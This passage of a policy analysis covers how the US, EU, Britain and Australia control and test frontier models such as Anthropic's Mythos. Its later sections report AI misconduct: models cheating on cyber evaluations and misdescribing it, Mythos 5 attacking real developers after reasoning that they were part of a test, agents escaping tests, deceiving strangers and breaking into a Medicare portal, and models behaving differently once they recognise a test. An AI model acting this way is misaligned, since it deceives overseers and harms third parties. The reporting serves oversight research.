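The letter also changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A general release had to wait until the administration cleared it on 8 July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the framework. He also said the bureau did not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to approve such letters, as it does for a licence.

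Officials finished the framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that one unknown was whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Washington could influence which models regulators in Brussels or Canberra can test, as well as which ones Europeans and Australians can buy.

The companies dislike this arrangement too. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models but wants Congress to define it in law. OpenAI said government approval of who gets access should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

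### The Commission's response

The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded on 14 June. He accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He called the problem a shared challenge and said the Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also said the episode was a reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, and argued that existing EU law could help it manage the risks on its own terms.

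The Commission had little else to offer. Its enforcement powers over model providers would not take effect for another seven weeks, and they would not have helped, because the AI Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model but not to supply one. Anthropic was also obeying an American order backed by criminal penalties, so a European fine could not have given it a lawful way to restore the service. European experts outside the Commission agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed on what to do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

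### Limits that companies set themselves

The companies' own decisions support the other half of the view. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model from April, is an example of staged release. The developer first gives a powerful model to people who can fix the weaknesses it finds, then offers it more widely once they have had time to act or better safeguards are ready. Anthropic reached the wider stage in June with Fable 5. It set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that they would be less likely to miss dangerous ones, and passed blocked requests to an older model.

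OpenAI's Daybreak programme used a similar method for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

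Neither Brussels nor Canberra has publicly made a frontier company hold back a model in this way. The companies can see test results months before any foreign regulator, and they control the servers. They acted before anyone outside the companies had proved that the models were dangerous. A public authority that has to give reasons for its decisions would find that difficult.

A company that sets its own limit can also change it. Within about two months of announcing Glasswing, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to the public. It may have had good reasons, because it had built new safeguards in the meantime, but no outside body had to agree that they were sufficient. The company also chose who benefited first, and a hospital in Melbourne or Lyon had no right to a place in Glasswing, however badly it needed one.

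Staged release also restricts customers but not the developer, so a company can be careful about whom it sells to and still be careless with a model that only its own researchers use. OpenAI had not sold anyone the model behind the Medicare break-in.

The leading companies have published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promise internal controls on their models, a team to apply them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. They choose the auditors themselves. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that broke its promises. The most likely enforcer of even this voluntary limit is therefore in Washington.

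### What Washington's power can and cannot do

In practice, the June order affected Americans and foreigners alike, because Anthropic had to cut off both. The harm to American businesses and to the reputation of American AI gave the government and Anthropic a reason to settle quickly, and the shutdown lasted 19 days. The nationality rule was also easy to get round. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that nothing stopped an American from using the model and passing the answers to a foreigner. On this evidence, Washington can shut off a leading model for a short time, with considerable harm to American interests, which is a weaker power than the ability to keep one from Europeans indefinitely.

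The next order might be more selective. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, and the second letter already relied on a list of approved organisations. If a company can sort its customers by nationality, the government can cut off foreigners without hurting Americans. Merchant's argument for settling terms in advance is therefore stronger than the short shutdown suggests.

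Foreign customers could also leave. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. This gives Washington some reason for restraint, though less with Australia, because Canberra would not move its sensitive work to a Chinese supplier.

The power to withhold a model is also different from the power to make it safer. The two overlapped in June, when Anthropic improved its safeguards to get its product back. The improvement applied to users everywhere, so Europeans and Australians benefited without having to do anything. But Washington chose which fault mattered. Its concern was cyberattacks and national security, and the June executive order covers advanced hacking ability but not, for example, manipulation or the effects of chatbots on children, which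 European and Australian law both address. A foreign government that relied on Washington would be protected only against the risks Washington cares about.

Even in cybersecurity, cutting off foreign users solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, six days after Lutnick's letter and while Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide. No foreign customer was involved, so an order restricting who could use a company's models could not have stopped it. The order also took the models away from network defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

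The hardest problem for managed dependence is that it could weaken Australia's ability to regulate. Merchant recommends that the Australian AISI concentrate on national security tests and drop the broader job of supporting regulators, since better-funded institutes abroad already do much of that work. But the planned AI regulator would rely on the institute to assess models. A small institute that did only classified testing might be little help to an official judging whether a chatbot was safe for teenagers.

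Hosting the training of American models could create a sharper conflict. Merchant writes that Washington would need confidence that Australia would not use its jurisdiction over the data centres against American interests. Albanese, however, hopes that hosting training will give Australia more influence over the companies. Australia can't fully have both Washington's confidence and that influence. An order to stop training a dangerous model at an Australian site is exactly what an American investor would fear, but if Australia promised never to issue one, it would give up the main regulatory advantage of having the site.

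Merchant replies, with good reason, that a regulator with no access has little to regulate. If companies stop offering their best models in Australia, officials cannot require a safer version for Australian users, and hospitals lose a tool for defence while attackers elsewhere keep theirs. Joint security testing could also give Australian staff skills and contacts useful in other work. The European Commission has sought access to Mythos while preparing to enforce the AI Act, so a government can attempt to gain access and regulate at the same time.

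Australia can manage the conflict more easily if it asks for more than supply. Merchant already wants planning approvals for data centres to depend on commitments about capacity and price, and the same approvals could require incident reports and independent testing. Agreements with the AI companies could state that cooperation does not limit Australian law. Australia could get these terms most easily before the companies build, while it still has land and electricity to offer. Some companies might choose Canada in response, which has similar advantages and is also in Five Eyes.

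## The view that Europe and Australia must build their own AI or act with other countries

Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, drew a harsher lesson from the June shutdown than Merchant did. He told French employers in August that dependence exposed Europe to a "kill switch", according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). Whoever controlled the best models, the data centres or the essential parts could cut Europeans off to coerce or punish them. Negotiated terms would not remove this risk, because Washington could break them.

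Some people who share this worry want Europe and Australia to build their own AI. Others want governments in the same position to act together, so that American companies face the same demands from many countries. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, supports both.

### How home-built AI could strengthen a regulator

European politicians mostly defend home-built AI for growth and security reasons, but it also matters for regulation. Suppose the Commission finds that a model helps novices break into hospital networks, and the developer refuses to fix it. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU. By then, hospitals may be using it to write patients' notes and banks to detect fraud. If they have nothing to switch to, the order hurts them immediately, and the developer can guess that the Commission will hesitate to issue it. The developer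 then has less reason to cooperate earlier, when the Commission is only asking for documents or a fix. A good European substitute would make the threat of withdrawal more believable.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of Siemens and the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June, makes a broader version of this point. He said Europe had to be strong enough in the technology to have options, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*.

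The argument is weaker when the Commission is dealing with a single company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models, so a bank that lost one could move to another. Italy had no chatbot of its own to replace ChatGPT in 2023, but its regulator still got OpenAI to make changes. A European model would matter more if Washington cut off every American supplier, or if all their models had the same fault. A shared fault is quite plausible. If Anthropic was right that every other model it tested could write the code Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, a regulator that objected to the code would have had to act against all of those models.

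A home-built model would also do little to stop attackers, because criminals outside Europe could still use American models against European hospitals, whichever model the hospitals used.

### Europe's gigafactories

On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres where businesses and researchers could train and run models. It had told the European Parliament in June that relying on large foreign cloud companies put the continuity of services at risk, according to KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. The five biggest cloud providers in the EU are all American.

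Four of the sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Commission hopes that €10 billion from the EU and national governments will attract €20 billion from private investors.

Only a small part of the public money is certain. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU will pay up to €100 million for a medium site in a first phase and up to €400 million in a second. A large site can receive up to €200 million and then €800 million. The maximum for all seven sites is €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. The second phase depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

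The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in AI gigafactories in 2025, but by June 2026 only about ten bids seemed likely, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA*. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that participants doubted there would be enough customers. Few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender requires an equal split between training models and running them, whereas industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% running.

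Some companies are bidding anyway. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a consortium that includes Nokia and the telecommunications company Telia. The Commission expects to choose the winners early in 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of its contract being signed, so most of the new capacity will probably arrive in 2028 or later.

Von der Leyen thinks Europe needs far more than this. After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, she said "tech sovereignty" would require an investment of €500 billion or more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The figure covers chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models, according to Report's *Costa* (2026). She promised a proposal on how to pay for it, and the leaders will discuss the subject again on 5 February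 2027.

American spending helps explain the size of her figure. The gigafactory programme is worth about US$34 billion, according to DW (2026). The National reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were expected to invest US$450 billion in AI this year, about 13 times as much.

### The envoy's target

On 30 November Snabe proposed raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from less than 5% to 15% by 2030. Because other regions are building too, Europe would have to do much more than triple its capacity. Even if the world's capacity only doubled each year for four years, Europe would need 48 times what it has now. The seven gigafactories would more than double the capacity of the EU's existing network of 19 public AI centres, which is far short of that. If the Commission counted American-owned data centres on European soil, the target would be easier to reach,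 but Europe would still depend on American companies.

Snabe wants Europe to concentrate on industrial AI, for which European companies have engineering skills and data that American laboratories lack, according to Reuters' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*. His priorities include health, transport and robotics. He does not want Europe to race for the largest model. Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* cites his count of 59 leading models in the United States, 35 in China and two in Europe, including Britain.

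This may be the better economic plan, but it would give a regulator only part of the substitute it needs. A model that controls factory robots cannot replace the general assistant that a hospital or ministry relies on. The plan is also only advice so far. The Commission will review it in March 2027, according to ANSA's *L'Ue punta al 15% della capacità globale di calcolo IA*.

Building their own AI could make governments less willing to regulate it. Snabe also wants simpler rules and faster certification of AI systems. A government that has put billions into European AI has a reason to keep the rules light, because a rule written with OpenAI in mind also binds Mistral. During the final negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers.

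### Australia's AI factories

The most detailed Australian proposal, as Merchant describes it, would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" to develop AI at home. It is not government policy, and the National AI Plan focuses on getting businesses and agencies to use AI.

Merchant thinks spending A$5 billion on an Australian model would be a waste. One estimate puts the cost of developing frontier models at about US$500 billion, so A$5 billion is less than 1% of what Australia would need. It would buy a model some way behind the best, which would cost more than importing American models and couldn't replace them if Australia's access to them were restricted. France and Canada have invested heavily in their national developers, Mistral and Cohere, but Merchant judges that the two companies are falling further behind and turning to services for businesses. Merchant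 also opposes betting on a new method that needs less computing, because it might arrive too late and richer laboratories would probably adopt it too.

This seems right about security work and about industries in which companies compete on the quality of their AI, but it is too strict for much ordinary work. A hospital that loses access to its best model still has to write discharge letters, and last year's model can help with those. Australia would not need to spend A$5 billion training such a model, because it can download open-weight models for free. If it wants insurance against losing access, it would do better to spend the money on machines and staff to run them.

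Countries can also share the cost of building. Canada and Germany will invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). LawZero is trying to develop a new kind of AI that is safe by design. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also argues for scale. He has called the national design of the gigafactory programme "completely stupid" and thinks any successful project has to be European, according to Clubic.

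### How far behind the substitutes are

Mistral's Large 4 came out 14 months after GPT-5, the OpenAI model that it roughly matches. One comparison can't show whether Mistral is catching up or falling further behind. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models at seven months, which is a reasonable guide to the lag for the best open-weight models, although the average also includes Chinese models whose weights are not public.

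How much these gaps matter depends on the task. GPT-5 came out eight months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so a hospital that used Large 4 to search its network for weaknesses could miss some that an attacker with a newer model would find. The difference would hardly matter for translating leaflets.

Home-built models would still run on American chips. In June, every gigafactory bid known at the time planned to use only Nvidia's, according to Clubic, and Nvidia's CUDA software makes it hard to change supplier later. Mistral's own data centre near Paris has 13,800 Nvidia chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American, to secure hardware for the gigafactories. The European Court of Auditors, cited by Clubic, expects the EU's share of world chip production to rise only from 9.8% to 11.7% by 2030.

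Merchant concludes that domestic data centres would swap dependence on an American cloud company for dependence on an American chip supplier. The second dependence is less urgent. If Washington cuts off a closed model, users lose it at their next request. Stopping chip exports could slow Europe's or Australia's growth, but Washington could not easily switch off the chips already delivered, so their owners would have time to look for others.

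### Open-weight models as a fallback

An organisation that wants this kind of insurance has to install a model in advance and check that it can do the work. Small models run on a single server, but the largest need many expensive chips.

Merchant thinks that running all of Australia's AI on Australian-owned machines would be inefficient and probably infeasible. Merchant notes that Australian-owned computing providers such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud are a fraction of the size of the American ones. None of them hosts a frontier model. Local open-weight models could plausibly keep the most important hospital and government services going while customers looked for another supplier.

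The June shutdown did not test this, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to its American competitors.

The supply of new open models is also uncertain. Merchant expects developers to have less reason to give away their best systems as competition between the United States and China intensifies, and thinks governments may restrict releases. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models. Running a Chinese model locally avoids sending data to China, but the weights could still contain a hidden flaw.

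If the Commission ordered a closed model off the market because it helps hackers, users might fall back on an older open model. That model would probably be less dangerous, but the Commission would have less control over it, because anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall its copies.

### Testing together

Governments that can't afford to build a frontier model can still share the work of testing one. The main forum for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members, including Australia, the EU, Britain and the United States, compare methods and run joint tests. The network can't give companies orders, and its members don't have to act on its findings.

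The agreements Australia signed with the British and Canadian institutes in May are narrower. Charlton described them as a way to pool knowledge and did not mention joint decisions. Australia gains the most from them. By Merchant's figures, the three institutes have about A$150 million a year between them, and Britain provides nearly nine-tenths of it.

The agreements can't give Australia more access to unreleased models than the companies have chosen to allow Britain. But testers need nobody's permission to examine open-weight models. Merchant wants Australia to lead the Five Eyes countries in jointly testing the main open models for cyber risks, which a group of institutes could do without help from Washington or the developers.

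### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a global "technology stability" body. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had earlier proposed a similar "Geotechnology Stability Board".

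Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gave the board the more demanding job of testing models before release to make sure they did what they were meant to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on a Canadian government system for export controls, Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would be created.

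The Financial Stability Board shows what such a body could do. The G20 countries set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its recommendations have no legal force, but they have influence because its members include the countries where the biggest banks are based, whose regulators can give those banks orders. The board publishes a list of banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

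For now, only the EU could turn an AI board's advice into an order. The United States, where nearly all the frontier companies are based, rejects international regulation, and Canada, Britain and Australia have no law in force that lets a regulator order changes to a frontier model. The board might still help the European Commission, because an American company would find it harder to dismiss a warning from many countries as European protectionism. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain and two other groups have urged EU leaders to back the Canadian proposal.

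### A global pact

Twenty countries, including Canada, Finland, Norway and Germany, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. They invited UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement does not oblige its signatories to create the institution. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

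All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion. The main obstacle to cooperation is the divide between the US and China, described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The EU has tried again since the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk. Von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with Congress but expects it to take time. It may take longer than that suggests, because the president negotiates treaties, two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. A treaty could bind the United States in a way the other arrangements could not, but governments have not yet agreed on a text.

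### What joint action can add

The governments that want to act together do not all want the same thing. At the G7 summit in June, days after Washington's order to Anthropic, von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest that citizens and companies could "safely use the best AI models", according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Europe was asking for access as well as safety. Britain has agreements under which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to providing AI for government use. Australia hopes to become a hub for running AI models in the Asia-Pacific, a plan that depends largely on American investment in data centres. All three have something to lose by pressing the companies too hard. There is also disagreement about who should write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, fears that a few Silicon Valley companies will set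 standards that shut out smaller competitors, according to CityNews.

Any joint body would also need access to the models. Without American support, it could test only open-weight models, products already on sale, and whatever the companies chose to show it. Washington's secret framework for reviewing new models may also stop companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, governments would get no more access by asking together than by asking alone.

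Joint action could make a real difference because a company would probably rather pass one test that ten countries accept than ten separate ones. Together, the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia have nearly 600 million people, and if all four made the same test a condition of sale, a company would have to give up all those customers to avoid it. Each would need a binding law to do that, and so far only the EU has one.

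## Whether regulators can get inside the models

A government has to examine a frontier model to judge it. The Commission thinks the AI Act entitles it to all the access it needs. Merchant thinks foreign governments will get only the access that Washington and the companies agree to. The best evidence on who is right comes from Anthropic's Mythos models, which British and EU officials both tried to examine from April 2026. The British had experienced testers but no legal powers, while the EU had a new law but much less testing experience.

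### Four levels of access

Access to a model can mean anything from a customer's account to a desk in the developer's office. In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who could only send a model questions and read its answers would miss too much. They wanted auditors to inspect and alter the model's internal workings and to see the developer's documents and test results. Their argument was then largely about what a tester might overlook, and researchers have since found cases that support it. The right level of access still depends on what the tester wants to know.

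A tester with an ordinary account can check whether a company's safeguards hold but can't tell why a model refuses a request. If the model declines to help with an attack on a hospital's network, it may lack the skill, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. Asking the model doesn't help much either. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not allow. When the testers asked about the cheating, the models' answers both acknowledged it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

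At the second level, the company switches off its filters. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were off when the UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), because the institute wanted to see the models' raw capabilities. It measures these on simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take human experts about 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Officials can use such a score to judge how much the model would help a criminal who got past the filters, provided no filter affected the test. Even with the filters off, the model refuses some requests because the developer trained it to.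 A tester can often remove these refusals by training the model further, but only if the company permits it or hands over the weights.

The third level adds records of what the model did and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but companies usually show customers only a summary. The UK AISI needed the full text to understand an incident during its July tests, when Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code with real software developers unconnected to the tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Someone who saw only the attack could have thought the model had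 made an honest mistake about the setting.

However, written reasoning has gaps. In the cheating tests, some models wrote almost nothing about the step that broke the rules, and others considered whether an action was cheating and then took it.

A company's logs are more useful than model weights for investigating incidents because they record what a model did, which no test of the finished model can show. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by going back through its own records. An outside tester could have questioned the same model for weeks, with every filter off, without learning that it had broken into a government website.

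At the deepest level, testers work with the weights and talk to the company's staff. The weights let them observe and change the activity inside the model as it runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by a user called cheema (2026), shows why this could matter to a regulator. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review its own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier Anthropic models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic's published report includes little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, which is cheema's complaint. A tester with a customer's account cannot find out, but one with the weights could try to suppress the internal signs of recognition, rerun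 the tests and compare the results. Such tools are imprecise, but testers at the other levels may be falsely reassured if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

Staff can explain which tests the company dropped, which results worried them and who decided to release the model anyway. Such access remains rare and depends on invitation. In September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

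Companies have fair reasons to be careful with the deeper levels of access. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model permanently. The July incident showed that a skilled government tester can lose control of an unfiltered model. The agent created false identities and sent deceptive emails to strangers before the UK AISI shut down its tests and isolated the affected machines, within about an hour of a security alert. The institute found no resulting harm. A regulator that demands an unfiltered model therefore needs a secure place to run it.

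### The Mythos episode from April to December

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The UK AISI was among the first to test it and published its results within six days of the announcement. Two days later, the British government wrote to business leaders about what to do (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

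EU countries had almost no information about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked from the talks, but it could not test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice but did not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

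Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market and so had no binding duties there. The Decoder blamed the lack of a European body with the skills of the UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and has tested at least 16 models. Caroli's point explains why the Commission could not demand access, but not why Britain got it, since the British institute could not demand it either. Anthropic gave the institute access because it found the institute useful and trusted it.

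In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber on its own initiative. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, welcomed the offer and said access could go to the AI Office, its parent department in the Commission, or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. He couldn't say how the Commission would keep such access secure. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without reaching that stage, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier avoided the question.

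Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model at the end of May, after EU officials met the company in San Francisco, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. The two sides still had to settle the conditions, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* describes this as access the company would gain through Mythos itself. If ENISA used a model on Anthropic's servers to search EU networks for weaknesses, it might also reveal those weaknesses to the company.

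Eleven days later, the US order cut off foreign access, which complicated the talks. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after Washington relaxed the order. Britain was in a better position because it had gained access early. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

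Not every European government wanted access to Mythos. The Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that accepting access on the provider's terms deepens dependence on American companies. He also thought agencies could often find software flaws without the most advanced models, according to Security.NL's *Kabinet roept op tot voorzichtigheid bij gebruik van AI-modellen zoals Mythos*. That is a reasonable argument about defending Dutch networks, but regulators can't learn what Mythos is capable of by testing a different model.

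On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners and left out the UK AISI for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

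ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that it was testing the model but would not receive 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Tests of Mythos 5 may reveal little about what attackers could do with its successor, because one new version of Mythos Preview had doubled the success rate on the UK AISI's simulated company network.

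On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep these models from the UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made.

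Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior American official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The UK AISI's early look at GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American testers had already finished testing the model. The request may also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the company has given no public reason beyond the restriction to American organisations.

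Britain seems to have recovered its access within weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He did not list the others, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) shows that pre-release testing continued in the autumn. The institute's post on that research, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic was sharing its most restricted line of models with Britain again.

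### Whether the Commission has used its own power

The episode is weak evidence about the AI Act. For most of it, the Commission had no power to demand anything from a model's provider. The Commission had held that power for five weeks when ENISA got access in September, but the offer dated from May, so the new power may or may not have sped up the talks.

ENISA can examine the model but doesn't enforce the Act. Regnier's statement in September mentioned only ENISA, so the AI Office, which does enforce the Act, may have no hands-on access of its own.

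The Commission appears not to have used its power under Article 92 to evaluate a model. It began with requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports that these were dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that one set covered security, outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release.

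In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The statement covers only one inquiry into two companies, but those companies are the most likely to be evaluated first.

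Four months is not long, and requests for information normally come first. The Commission also had to find a lead scientific adviser to lead the testing. Farrell pointed out that the post had been open to applicants since late 2024 and was still empty in April. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has now filled it.

The Commission could probably have tried the power on Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. Fable 5 was already on general sale, so from 2 August the Commission could have argued that the shared model was on the European market and asked for a version with the filters off. Anthropic might have replied that the restricted Mythos 5 was a separate product it had not offered in Europe. Mythos 5.1 would be harder to reach if Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations, unless it shares its underlying model with something Europeans can buy.

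A demand of this kind would also show whether Brussels or Washington has the stronger claim on the companies. The White House made a request in September, and a company that cited it to refuse the Commission would probably have a poor defence against a fine. An export order like the one in June carries criminal penalties, so Anthropic would almost certainly obey Washington again. Merchant's view is therefore strongest when the US government is willing to issue a formal order, while the Commission's powers count for more when the only obstacle is a company's reluctance or an informal request from an American official.

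Britain's experience supports Merchant more directly. The UK AISI has had deeper access than any EU body is known to have had, including to unfiltered models and their full reasoning. But when the access stopped, it could do nothing except wait while ministers talked to Washington. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Farrell proposes pairing a body as skilled as the UK AISI with a regulator that has the EU's powers. That would have helped in April, when British testers could measure the danger but no European authority could have required Anthropic to act on it.

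### Australia's access

The Australian AISI was already testing frontier models in its first month, but it also depends on companies' consent. Neither its memorandums of understanding nor Australia's agreement with Anthropic obliges a company to give the institute access to its next model, and each company can choose when Australian testers see a model and how much access they get. Testing could mean using a customer's account or an unfiltered pre-release version, and the government would learn very different things from each.

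The May agreement with Britain, which the AI Security Institute describes as covering evaluation practice and research findings, doesn't change this. When the institute has no access to a model, as with Mythos 5.1, it has no findings of its own about that model to share. At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Accepting would improve Australia's testing skills but give it no new access to closed models.

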